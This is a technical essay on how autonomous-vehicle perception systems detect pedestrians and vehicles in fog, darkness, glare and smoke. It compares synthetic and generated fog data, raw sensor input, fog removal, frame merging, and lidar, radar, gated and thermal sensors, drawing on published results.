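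This may also explain why the network trained on very heavy fog did slightly worse in that fog than the networks trained on moderate and heavy fog. Many labelled objects in its training images were invisible, so it could reduce its error on them only by guessing. Chaar and Weidl similarly suggest that severe loss of visual information limits what a network can learn.

They recommend installing several networks for different conditions, but they didn't compare them with one network trained on every density. Mohamed and Huang found that a mixture of densities let them use 25% fewer artificial images without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Panwar and colleagues also got better results from several densities than from one. With a single network, the car also wouldn't need to estimate the fog's density before choosing a network.

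This study used artificial fog, and real fog would probably be harder. The formula for adding fog leaves out the fog's own photon noise and fades the noise in the original photograph along with the object. In real fog with a visibility distance of 50 metres, the signal-to-noise ratio for a pedestrian 50 metres away would be about 2.5 per pixel, assuming the same daytime light and clothing as in the earlier fog example. In an artificial image with 256 brightness levels, it would be about 20, and most of the noise would come from rounding. A network can learn to use differences in these images that it would not find on a real road.

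Chaar and Weidl also had to estimate the distance of every pixel with another network, because the formula requires it. If that network puts a distant pedestrian too close to the camera, the artificial fog in front of them will be too thin.

### Labels for people nobody can see

Even a company with hundreds of hours of footage recorded in fog would need correct labels for it. Lidar can often provide these in darkness and glare. But fog also weakens and scatters laser light, so people hidden in the camera image may be missing from the lidar measurements too.

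*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) recorded driving in Swiss fog, rain, snow and darkness. The lidar data were too poor in bad weather for people to mark objects in three dimensions, so they labelled the camera images instead. As in the older ACDC collection, annotators first worked from the image alone, then consulted a clear-weather recording of the same place. *MUSES* also gave them lidar measurements, neighbouring frames, brightened versions of the image and data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. These additional sources come from the same drive as the image, so they can reveal a car or pedestrian that is missing from the clear-weather recording.

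Labelling took an average of 4.6 hours per image, or 11,827 hours for 2,500 images. At that rate, one person working full-time would need more than 80 years to label every frame of one hour of video at ten frames a second. Drawing boxes around objects is much quicker than labelling every pixel, but it doesn't make hidden objects easier to find. Where all the sources failed, the annotators marked the pixels as unknown, so the network has no correct labels to learn from where they would help most. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) describes an earlier collection with 3,808 real foggy images, but only 16 images of dense fog with detailed labels.

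Radar gets through fog better than lidar, but its images are hard for people to interpret. The annotators for *RADIATE* (2020) marked more than 200,000 objects on 44,000 radar images and checked them against the camera images, but fog degraded the camera images. If the radar reflection is weak and the camera image is blank, an annotator can't be sure whether the reflection comes from a pedestrian or a signpost.

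Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the scene before they add the fog. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) recorded four road scenes in a climate chamber, first in clear air and then in fog as the visibility rose from 10 to 100 metres. A computer could then label the foggy lidar points by comparing them with the clear recording. *Fog-FWL* (2026) similarly combines about 100 clear lidar frames to locate each surface, so the label remains correct even if the fog later hides the object completely.

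This requires everything to stay still, but the pedestrians who matter most are moving. Fog chambers are also short. Mohamed and Huang mention one only 30 metres long, which is long enough to recreate very dense fog but too short to place a person 100 metres away in thinner fog.

On the road, a car can sometimes produce its own labels as it approaches an object. If a parked van first becomes visible at 30 metres, software can work out where it was in the earlier frames and label it there. This doesn't work for someone who crossed the road and disappeared again. The method can also label objects in images that contain no trace of them, a problem that Chaar and Weidl's densest training images probably had.

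### Adding fog to clear images

Artificial fog solves the labelling problem because developers can label an image first and add the fog afterwards. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied the optical formula to clear photographs from Cityscapes, producing 550 refined foggy images that kept their detailed labels and 20,000 without detailed labels.

According to *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), an effective way to test artificial fog is to take a network trained in clear weather, train it further on the artificial images and check whether it improves in real fog. Several methods have passed this test. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* reports gains from artificial fog, and further significant gains from moving in steps from light artificial fog to dense real fog. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely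 Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) used 25,000 entirely computer-generated street scenes. Their networks did better than earlier ones on real fog around Zurich, and combining their scenes with the older artificial images improved results further.

Mohamed and Huang added artificial fog to images on a much larger scale, using 270,000 images from Waymo's dataset. Older methods often took distances from lidar and added no fog beyond its range, so a distant hill could look sharper than the car in front. The new method estimates distances from the image itself and bases the fog's colour on more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time.

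The benefit in real fog was small, however. The researchers trained detectors on the artificial images, then trained them further on real foggy ones. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse than detectors trained on the real images alone, apparently because they had learned peculiarities of the artificial fog and kept them. When the researchers made the adjustments in the second stage ten times as large, the problem shrank and mAP rose to as much as 1.2 percentage points above that of a detector trained only on real fog. Adding more artificial fog did improve results on artificial fog, so a developer who tested only on such images would have greatly overestimated the benefit in real fog.

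Human viewers' preferences are also a poor guide to how useful the images are for training. People notice a blue tint or a hill that is too sharp, but hardly anyone would notice that the fog contains too little photon noise.

### Generated weather

Video generators can change more of a scene than a fog formula can. For example, they can turn day into night and add lit windows and headlights. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from Nvidia. The researchers started with a general video generator trained on tens of millions of clips and trained it further on about 20,000 hours of driving. To create a new clip, their software draws the lanes, vehicles and people from a labelled recording as simple shapes. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, for instance from a sunny morning to a foggy night. The generator then produces a video that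 matches both the shapes and the new description, so the original recording's labels still apply.

The researchers then trained camera-based detectors with and without the generated clips and tested them on real recordings. When they included generated clips, each pass through the data had equal numbers of generated and real clips. The scores below are for vehicles and use a version of average precision that tolerates some error in distance.

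| Training clips | All conditions | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 29.9% | 26.5% | 28.5% |
| 2,000 real, plus generated | 33.7% | 30.8% | 32.1% |
| 20,000 real | 45.9% | 41.8% | 44.8% |
| 20,000 real, plus generated | 48.9% | 44.2% | 47.8% |

Generated clips improved the results in real fog and at night, but ten times as many real clips improved them much more. When added to 20,000 real clips, the generated ones raised the score by 2.4 points in fog and 3.0 over all conditions, so most of their benefit seems to come from greater variety in general, not from anything specific to fog. Part of it may come from longer training, since each pass contained twice as many clips. In another test, with six cameras instead of one, adding as many generated clips as real ones lowered the score in fog from 32.0% to 31.7%, while adding half as many raised it to 32.8%.

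For detecting lane markings, Ren and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which applies filters for fog, rain and darkness to the real images. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of markings found with the share of detections that were correct. In fog, the F1 score rose from 0.524 with real data alone to 0.551 with the filters and 0.573 with generated clips. At night it rose from 0.547 to 0.563 and 0.581, and in rain from 0.458 to 0.483 and 0.506. The filters achieved about half the gain that the generated clips did. The advantage of generated clips over real data alone shrank as the real dataset grew, from 9.4% in fog with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. The researchers attribute this to saturation and expect more varied descriptions to help.

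Generated clips helped most when the researchers aimed them at a known weakness. Their driving network had trained on few scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, so they generated about 3,000 clips of such scenes and of sharp left turns in various weather. These clips made up at most 2% of the training set, but the error in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 11%, while the average error hardly changed. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found for real recordings.

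A generator lets a company turn compute into training data, which gives some support to the case for more compute. But the generator had to learn what fog looks like from real recordings, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generators struggle with extreme weather because those recordings contain so little of it. The shortage is even worse for researchers outside large companies. *AutoAWG* (2026) describes a generator whose developers couldn't find enough public video of bad weather, so they made their own by zooming in on each still image in ACDC to imitate the view from a moving car. Zooming makes a distant car larger but leaves it equally faint, whereas on a real road it would become clearer as the camera approached.

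### Details a camera would not record

A generated image can contain information that no camera would have captured. If a generator adds thick fog, with visibility of 50 metres, to a recording of a pedestrian 100 metres away, it might draw a faint but recognisable figure where a real image would show almost nothing. A network trained on such clips learns to rely on people being visible at distances where real fog would hide them, and may treat an empty patch of fog as evidence that the road is clear. If the generator instead hides the pedestrian but the label remains, the network learns to predict pedestrians without visible evidence.

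Developers can't easily prevent either error, because the descriptions in Ren and colleagues' system use phrases such as "barely visible" instead of giving a visibility distance. With a physical fog model, they could calculate how much contrast should remain at 100 metres. The researchers used another AI model to check the videos for faults, and it rejected 3% of them. However, its instructions listed disappearing objects as a fault, and a car driving away in real fog does disappear, so the filter might have removed some of the more realistic clips.

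*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) compared generated images with real ones from *ACDC*. The generated images were mostly closer to the real ones than earlier artificial images were, but at night they were worse than those from an older type of generator. The researchers suspect that diffusion models, the type they used, have difficulty changing brightness and light. A generated night scene may look convincing even though its headlights illuminate the road too far ahead or a dark coat is too bright. In a scene with a low sun, a generator could similarly draw a pedestrian inside a patch where a real sensor would have reached its maximum value.

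Generated objects can also end up slightly out of place, so that their outlines don't match their labels. *Do We Need Perfect Data?* (2025) addresses this by training the network to be less certain near the edges of objects. A few misplaced pixels matter little for a nearby bus, but they matter more for a pedestrian 100 metres away, who may be only about six pixels wide.

Waymo (2026) built its generator, the Waymo World Model, on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera images and lidar measurements, and engineers can ask for fog or night in ordinary language. It can also convert dashcam videos into an estimate of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The company uses it to simulate situations its cars have rarely or never met, but has published no figures on whether this improves detection in real fog or darkness.

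Lidar data may be harder to generate correctly than camera images. Genie 3 was trained on ordinary video, which doesn't show how far a laser reaches into fog, so that information has to come from Waymo's own recordings. Nvidia's lidar generator reproduces the general effect of rain, with more missing reflections when the description mentions rain. Smoke is more difficult. Waymo shows a simulated drive out of a raging fire, but neither ACDC nor MUSES has a set of smoky images on which outside researchers could test a network trained on such scenes.

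## Image processing and model design

Two networks with the same design and training recordings could perform differently at night if the car's image processor smoothed and brightened the pictures for only one of them. Choices like this take little extra training compute, but they determine how much of the sensor's information training can use.

### Raw sensor values or ordinary images

An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, while raw images usually have 12 bits or more, which gives at least 4,096. The image processor fits these into 256 levels with tone mapping, a curve that makes the steps between levels narrow for dark values and wide for bright ones. A common version, gamma correction, raises the brightness to a power of about 1/2.2.

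Suppose a pixel is full at 10,000 electrons. Without gamma correction, each step would be 39 electrons wide, so the unlit road at 10 electrons and the dark coat at 8 would both become 0. Gamma correction makes them 11 and 10 instead. Its steps in that range are only about 2 electrons wide, less than the noise of 3.7 electrons, so rounding loses very little and an average over many pixels still shows the difference between the road and the coat.

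In bright areas, the order of operations matters more. Suppose fog gives 5,000 electrons per pixel and a pedestrian at twice the visibility distance gives 6 fewer. One step is 59 electrons wide at that brightness. Photon noise of 71 electrons spreads the pixel values over several steps, so pooling many frames could in principle still reveal the pedestrian. But *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists noise removal as the first operation of a typical image processor, before gamma correction. If it removed almost all the noise, the pedestrian and the fog would fall on the same step about nine times in ten, and pooling more frames could not then separate them.

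Other processing steps can also degrade the image. Each pixel of a colour sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and the processor fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Li and Li (2026) note in *FreqAdapt* that this can blur fine patterns, and that strong sharpening amplifies noise and draws halos around edges.

In most experiments, however, switching to raw images alone has made little difference. Li and Li, one of whom works at Li Auto, trained detectors on five sets of photographs, once with raw values and once with 8-bit images. On each set, the two scores differed by at most 0.3 points, and the 8-bit images scored slightly higher on three of the five.

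Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) broke the comparison down by weather and light in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*. They took 7,785 photographs of streets, gardens and interiors and kept both versions of each. The table gives the average mAP over the six detectors they trained in all three ways.

| Training | Normal | Low light | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit images, after pretraining on 8-bit images | 34.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 25.1% |
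| Raw images, after pretraining on 8-bit images | 33.9% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 24.7% |
| Raw images, after pretraining on raw images | 34.8% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 26.0% |

Raw images helped only when the researchers had also pretrained the network on them. Even then, the gain was 0.9 points in fog and 0.1 in low light, where raw values are supposed to help most. Part of the gain may also come from an extra training step, in which the network learned to imitate one pretrained on 8-bit images. But the researchers had applied gamma correction to the raw images too, so the comparison doesn't show what completely unprocessed values could do.

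An older study, *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots* (2022), reports much larger gains. Raw values improved detection by 3.7 points in complex night scenes, with a gain of 11.2 points for small objects, which the study attributes to details that the 8-bit images had lost in very bright areas. The benefit probably depends on how badly the image processor handled the highlights. Raw images are also harder to learn from, and *SimROD* (2025) identifies the main difficulties as the small number of training examples, the uneven spread of pixel values and sensor noise.

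A network designed for raw images can overcome some of these problems. Wang and colleagues replaced only the first layer of a detector. The new layer estimates how bright each part of the image is and processes green pixels separately from red and blue ones, because green pixels usually record more light in dark areas and reach their maximum sooner in bright areas. On Li and colleagues' photographs, mAP rose from 16.8% to 23.3% with only 0.2% more parameters. About 0.9 points of the gain came from pretraining on artificial raw images. The same detector without the new layer scored 18.4% on 8-bit images.

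But the new layer helped about as much in good conditions as in bad ones. The detector for 8-bit images kept 77% of its normal score in low light and 69% in fog, while the new one kept 78% and 69%. The 16.8% and the 23.3% both came from raw images, so this gain came from better use of the same information. More training compute alone might not have produced the gain, even though the images contained all the information needed for it.

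### High-dynamic-range sensors

Raw values don't help where the sensor itself has reached its maximum, so the camera has to collect less light there. Liu and colleagues simulated an Omnivision car sensor with two light detectors in every pixel, the smaller one 100 times less sensitive than the larger. The circuits read the larger detector twice, with high and low amplification, and software combines the three readings into one image.

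In the earlier example of a low sun, the sky gives 60,000 electrons and the pedestrian in front of it 30,000, so an ordinary pixel records 10,000 for both. The small detector would collect 600 and 300, a difference of about 12 times the photon noise in each pixel. The exposure is still long enough for the large detector to record the shaded roadside.

The simulated images show the same effect. In a tunnel, the large detector reached its maximum in the bright opening, but the combined image preserved contrast in the opening and on the dark walls. In a night scene, headlight flare saturated the large detector around a motorcyclist. The small detector recorded part of what was lost, so the rider became easier to see, and a deer in the dark part of the scene stayed visible. All the readings come from a single shot, so a moving pedestrian is in nearly the same place in each, whereas the pedestrian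 would move more between the shots of a camera that alternates long and short exposures.

These sensors strengthen the case for raw input. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes a collection of day and night images from a 24-bit Sony sensor, which has about 16.8 million brightness levels. If an image processor reduced these to 256 levels with ordinary gamma correction, the 18 lowest levels above zero would all become black. The amount of information lost depends on how much light each level represents, but it could be far greater than with an ordinary camera. Results from Li and colleagues' photographs may therefore underestimate how useful raw values are in a car.

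Neither raw values nor a high dynamic range can add light to a dark road or restore contrast lost to fog. Stray light in the lens still adds photon noise, even if no pixel saturates. The sun's disc may saturate even the small detector.

### Tesla's photon-counting claim

Tesla says it handles glare by bypassing the image processor. On an investor call in April 2025, a Wells Fargo analyst asked how cameras alone would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses "direct photon count" and skips the processor, which he said washes out the image and adds noise. He said the car can drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and can probably see slightly better in fog than the average person.

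Strictly speaking, a photon-counting sensor registers photons one at a time. Musk's description sounds more like raw input from an ordinary sensor.

This would help a lot in some situations. Suppose the sky near the sun gives 9,000 electrons per pixel and a pedestrian in front of it gives 7,000, both below the pixel's maximum of 10,000. If the image processor doubles the brightness to make the shaded road easier to see, both turn white. The raw values still differ by 2,000 electrons, about 21 times the noise, so a network trained on raw values could easily detect a pedestrian that one trained on the processed images could not.

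*ILLRAW* includes a comparison, taken from an earlier paper, that supports this. In photographs that software had artificially overexposed, a detector using raw values scored 87.7%, the same as in normal ones. With a conventional image processor, the score fell from 88.1% to 85.6%. In artificially darkened photographs, the detector using raw values scored 80.3% and the one with the processor scored 78.8%. So bypassing the processor can reduce the effects of too much light, although these photographs don't reproduce real driving into the sun.

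Musk's claim goes well beyond this. Bypassing the image processor doesn't help if the sky and the pedestrian have both saturated their pixels. A high-dynamic-range sensor might help, but the improvement would come from the sensor. In fog, raw values can at most preserve the faint contrast that reaches the lens, which is still better than rounding it away.

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to keep a presentation on direct photon counting secret because competitors could profit from it. The letter mentions test data recorded in low visibility but gives no results. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for a technical description of the method and a list of the hardware that uses it. Until Tesla publishes a comparison of the same network on raw and processed images from the same drives, outsiders can't tell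 how much the method improves detection.

### Cleaning the image or training on fog

Developers can also process an image further before the detector receives it, for example by using software to remove fog. Alternatively, they can train the detector on foggy images. Panwar and colleagues could compare the two approaches directly because *FogDrive* contains 666 simulated scenes, half of them at night, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

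The researchers trained a medium-sized YOLOv8 detector on clear images and three more on foggy ones, one for each fog density. They then tested three ways of removing fog from images for the detector trained on clear ones. The first, the dark channel prior, dates from 2009 and needs no training. It assumes that in clear air almost every small patch of an image is dark in at least one colour, treats any brightness there as fog and subtracts it. The other two used DehazeFormer-S, a small neural network from 2023, once as published and once after further training on pairs of clear and foggy *FogDrive* images.

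The table gives the mAP on 7,188 test images for each density. On the clear versions of those images, the first detector scored 69.2%.

| Detector and input | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, no fog removal | 56.1% | 45.9% | 27.2% |
| With DehazeFormer-S | 58.5% | 50.1% | 32.7% |
| With DehazeFormer-S, trained further | 60.9% | 55.9% | below 43.8% |
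| With the dark channel prior | 62.7% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| Trained on fog, no fog removal | 69.3% | 71.6% | 64.7% |

In dense fog, the best fog-removal method recovered about 40% of the lost performance, while training on fog recovered almost 90%. The detector trained on clear images found only 25% of the vehicles in dense fog, and the one trained on fog found 59%. In moderate fog, the detector trained on fog even beat the clear-weather result. Panwar and colleagues explain that the labels stop at 100 metres, so fog with 100-metre visibility hides few labelled vehicles but much of the distracting background.

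Real fog would probably reduce the advantage, since the formula for artificial fog adds no photon noise. *FogDrive* also has labels only for cars, vans, trucks and buses, which are much larger than pedestrians. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact scores.

The results also show that a better-looking image doesn't necessarily help a detector. The researchers measured how closely each cleaned image matched the clear original with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

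PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

The error here is the pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between the two images. In dense fog, DehazeFormer-S with further training reached 22.8 decibels and the dark channel prior 12.6, so the network's squared error was about ten times smaller. By SSIM, another common similarity measure, the dark channel prior's output was further from the clear original than the untreated foggy image was. The detector still did better with the dark channel prior. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the detector benefits from strong contrast and clear outlines, which barely improve scores on these measures.

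An image can also score well on PSNR while missing the object that matters. Suppose a program removes the fog from a two-megapixel image almost perfectly but paints over a distant pedestrian who covers 114 pixels, with an error of 50 brightness steps in each. This mistake would lower a PSNR of 22.8 decibels by only about 0.002 decibels. Training a program to minimise the average error therefore does little to make it preserve small, faint figures.

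By the data processing inequality, the cleaned image can't contain more information about the scene than the foggy one, and any detail the program adds may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' examples, brightening dark images helped detectors in dark areas but also led them to mistake trees for traffic cones and report vehicles that weren't there.

Cleaning can still be worthwhile if a company can't retrain its detector or has too few foggy images to train on. It also works better if the developers train it to improve detection instead of appearance. DynamicISP, which adjusts the image processing to each picture, is trained this way. In Li and Li's tests on underexposed photographs, it raised mAP from 24.4% with plain raw images to 26.5%.

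### Combining frames

As with neighbouring pixels, adding up n frames multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √n if the pedestrian stays in the same place. Ten frames therefore raise the per-pixel ratio for the coat on the unlit road from 0.53 to 1.7.

A single exposure ten times as long would do slightly better, with a ratio of 2.0, because the circuits add read noise only once. The difference is larger further from the headlights. Where the road gives 1 electron per frame and the coat 0.8, ten frames have a ratio of 0.28 and the long exposure has 0.53. But a long exposure blurs moving objects and makes headlights clip more of the image, and software can align separate frames more easily than it can undo either problem.

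LOD, a set of photographs that Li and Li used, contains a short and a long exposure of each scene. With raw values, the detector scored 24.4% on the short exposures and 31.4% on the long ones. This seven-point gain from the extra light is far larger than the 0.2-point difference between raw and 8-bit images on the short exposures, and it suggests what merging frames might achieve if nothing moved.

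On the road, the pedestrian moves. Someone crossing at 1.5 metres per second, 40 metres away, moves about 4.3 pixels between frames in the example camera at ten frames a second. The body is about 14 pixels wide, so any one pixel shows the coat for only about 3.3 frames. If we call this number m, adding n frames without following the pedestrian multiplies the ratio by

√n for n up to m, and m/√n for larger n

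The largest possible gain is therefore a factor of about 1.8, after three frames. With ten frames the gain almost disappears, and with 100 the ratio is only a third of its single-frame value.

To do better, the software has to follow the pedestrian. The car's movement is easier to predict than the pedestrian's. At 50 km/h, the car gets 14 metres closer in a second and the pedestrian's image grows by about half, which the software can calculate from the car's speed and an estimate of the distance. A faster camera reduces the movement between frames, but each frame then receives less light, so read noise has a larger effect.

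Trained networks achieve some of the gain. SOLOFusion, for example, performed better with a longer history of frames. More training might increase the gain, since a network can learn how people and vehicles usually move.

### Resolution and the car's computer

Engineers often shrink the images or the network to suit the car's limited computer. Reducing an image to a third of its width and height cuts the arithmetic to about a ninth. Li and colleagues did this with their 24-megapixel photographs because their detectors couldn't realistically process them whole. They left out all objects that covered fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), since these would disappear in the smaller images. That rule would exclude the pedestrian in the dark coat, who covers only about 720 pixels in the example camera at 40 metres.

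The way the software shrinks the image also matters in darkness. If it averages each block of nine pixels, it keeps all the light, and the signal-to-noise ratio over the pedestrian's whole body stays at about 14. If it keeps only one pixel in nine, the ratio drops below 5. The two methods produce images that look almost the same by day, but the second method's image is much worse at night.

A sensor with more pixels isn't always better at night. If engineers divide each pixel into four without enlarging the lens, each new pixel receives a quarter of the light but adds as much read noise as the original. The signal-to-noise ratio over a pedestrian's body falls from about 14 to 10.5. The finer image shows more of the pedestrian's shape by day, but processing it takes the network about four times as much arithmetic.

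Shrinking the network can reduce accuracy even more. *RAWild* (2026) reports results for three sizes of the same type of network, which labelled every pixel in artificial raw images. From smallest to largest, their mIoU was 26.3%, 44.0% and 45.5% in normal light, and 20.3%, 35.4% and 36.5% in low light. In low light, the smallest network was therefore about 16 points less accurate than the largest, but the middle one was only about one point less accurate. A company can use this gain from scale only if the car's computer is fast enough to run the larger networks.

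Image processing takes up part of the same computing time. Wang and colleagues ran a detector on a desktop graphics card, where it processed 40.8 images a second alone, 38.1 with their new first layer, and 30.7 with InvISP, a neural network that replaces the conventional image processor. InvISP also gave a lower mAP than ordinary 8-bit images. Speeds would differ on a car's chip, but losing a quarter of the frame rate to processing that doesn't improve detection wouldn't be worthwhile there either.

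Developers can also compress a network after training, for example by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits, which makes the arithmetic faster. This can bring back the rounding problem that raw input was supposed to avoid. If the first layer has 256 evenly spaced steps for values from 0 to 10,000 electrons, the road at 10 electrons and the coat at 8 both become 0 again, however precise the sensor was. Developers can prevent this by applying a brightness curve before the rounding or by using more bits in the first layer.

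Another way is the teacher-student training that Waymo uses, but the small network may first lose the ability to handle rare conditions. If fog makes up 0.1% of the images used in this training, the small network could match the large one on 99.9% of them and still miss every pedestrian in fog. Developers can reduce this risk by including many more foggy images. People don't need to label those images, because the large network supplies the answers, but the small network will also copy the large one's mistakes.

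## Lidar, radar, gated and thermal cameras, and what they add

Image processing and training can only use the light that a camera has recorded. A second sensor measures the same scene in a different way, so it can lower the error floor itself. In the notation used earlier,

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) ≥ I(X; Y₁)

where X stands for whether a pedestrian is there, Y₁ for the camera image and Y₂ for the other sensor's measurement. How much the second sensor adds depends on whether its signal gets through when visible light doesn't.

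### Lidar

A lidar sends out short pulses of near-infrared laser light, usually at about 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and times the reflections. A pulse takes about 333 nanoseconds to reach an object 50 metres away and return. Because the lidar supplies its own light, a pedestrian in a dark coat reflects as much of it on an unlit road as at noon. Glare also has little effect because a narrow-band filter in front of the detector blocks most light of other wavelengths.

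Fog is much more of a problem, because the laser light has to cross it twice:

returned signal = clear-air signal · e^(−2βd)

At a visibility distance of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, so a pedestrian 50 metres away returns e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of the clear-air lidar signal. A camera keeps 5% of the contrast at that distance. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a lidar can separate the pedestrian from the fog by time of arrival, as reflections from droplets near the car arrive first. But if those reflections are stronger than the pedestrian's, the lidar reports a point in the air in front of the car and misses the pedestrian.

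In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, with 50 metres of visibility, the lidar detected almost nothing beyond 36 metres, where 1.3% of the clear-air signal is left. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* reports a shorter lidar range in real fog, at most 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. A laser ten times as powerful would add less than 19 metres to the range, and nothing if reflections from the droplets set the limit, because those reflections would grow too.

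More training data didn't improve lidar detection in dense simulated fog. Panwar and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of fog densities and another on 2.5 times as many scenes of the same kind. For vehicles within 40 metres in dense fog, the mAP was 78.3% with the smaller training set and 75.8% with the larger one. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to how few lidar points survive, which they call a physical limit.

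### Radar

Car radar usually works at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 micrometres, so even the largest are about 100 times smaller than the wavelength, and the waves pass them with almost no loss. Smoke particles are generally smaller still, and light does not affect radar.

However, radar gives only a coarse picture. The radar used for *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022), a collection of 35,000 radar measurements from South Korean roads, distinguishes directions about one degree apart. At 100 metres, one degree spans 1.75 metres, more than three times the width of a pedestrian. A person standing next to a signpost would merge with it in the radar picture unless one of them was at least half a metre further from the car. Radar can also separate them by speed if the person is walking towards the car. Speed helps much less if the person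 is crossing the road at a right angle, because walking then brings them neither closer nor further away.

How strongly an object reflects radar also depends on its material. Paek and colleagues found that cars reflected most strongly from their metal wheels. People reflect radar less strongly than cars do, so results for cars are a poor guide to detecting pedestrians.

Many radars also discard most of what they measure, keeping only points whose reflection exceeds a threshold. Paek and colleagues report that the best network using such points alone scored 4.9% mean average precision (mAP) on the nuScenes dataset, compared with 69.7% for the best using lidar. They therefore stored the complete measurements, including height, which older car radars don't record. Without height, a bridge over the road can look like a lorry on the road. In their tests, a network that used height scored 58.4%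 for detecting cars, compared with 50.7% for one that ignored it.

### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated camera lights the whole scene with a laser flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. To photograph everything between 50 and 80 metres away, it opens the shutter 333 nanoseconds after the flash and closes it 200 nanoseconds later. Light scattered back by fog in the first 50 metres arrives before the shutter opens, so the image keeps most of its contrast. The short exposure also keeps out most sunlight and headlight glare.

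But the flash still has to cross the fog twice, so with 50 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 100 metres away returns only about six millionths of the clear-air signal. The gated camera's remaining problem in fog is a shortage of light, as on a dark road. The flash is near-infrared, which helps in thin smoke or haze. The 2021 survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* notes that near-infrared light gets through haze, light fog and smoke that stop visible light. In thick fog it should have little advantage, because most droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both near-infrared and visible light.

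A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, without sending out a signal. Musk's grey kitten on grey tarmac would probably stand out clearly, unless the tarmac were as warm as the kitten's fur. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cites work in which thermal cameras detected pedestrians at night from 165 metres, compared with 59 metres for a near-infrared camera with its own lamp. It also cites a finding that oncoming headlamps in fog cause no glare in thermal images.

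Smoke scatters hardly any thermal infrared radiation, according to *SmokeSeer* (2025), which uses thermal images to reconstruct scenes hidden by smoke. Hot smoke near a fire can still appear in the images because it emits its own radiation.

The evidence on how well thermal cameras work in fog is contradictory. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) calculates that even very dense fog barely weakens thermal radiation. Yet *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) shows a deep winter fog that reduced thermal contrast because the droplets absorbed the radiation. Droplet size probably explains much of the disagreement. Thermal wavelengths lie in the middle of the range of droplet sizes, so the radiation should pass fairly easily through a fog of very small droplets but not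 through one of large droplets. Condensation on the lens also blocks the radiation. A thermal image has no colour, so a car can't use it to check whether a traffic light is red.

| Sensor | Darkness | Fog | Smoke | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Depends on headlights and street lights | Loses contrast with distance | Much as in fog | Pixels reach their maximum, and stray light lowers contrast |
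| Lidar | Works as well as by day | Loses range quickly and reports false points | Loses range, probably less in thin smoke | Little affected |
| Radar | Unaffected | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected | Unaffected |
| Gated camera | Works with its own flash | Keeps contrast but receives little light | Better than an ordinary camera in thin smoke | Less affected than an ordinary camera |
| Thermal camera | Detects warm bodies without any light | Varies, probably with droplet size | Hardly affected, except by hot smoke | Headlamps cause no glare |

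### Adding a sensor at night and in fog

To test what other sensors add to a camera, Brödermann and colleagues trained one network on the camera images in *MUSES* and others on the same images combined with lidar, radar or event-camera data. They scored the networks by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines how many objects a network finds with how accurately it outlines them.

| Input | Clear | Fog | Day | Night |
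|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8% | 46.5% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1% | 49.4% | 51.7% | 42.2% |
| Camera and radar | 52.9% | 49.5% | 52.9% | 44.8% |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2% | 49.9% | 53.7% | 48.0% |
| All four | 55.3% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 49.7% |

Lidar raised the night score by 8.6 points, twice as much as it raised the day score. Using all four sensors shrank the gap between day and night from 10 points to 4.4. In the comparisons described earlier, larger camera networks hardly narrowed that gap. The networks with more sensors were also larger, because each sensor had its own encoder, but size alone would probably have raised the day and night scores about equally.

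The extra sensors helped less in fog than in clear weather, which widened the gap between the two conditions from 2.3 to 5 points. This fits the sensors' physical limits. The fog left 22% of the labelled objects with no lidar points and another 21% with fewer than ten. Radar penetrated the fog, but its resolution is too coarse to outline an object precisely.

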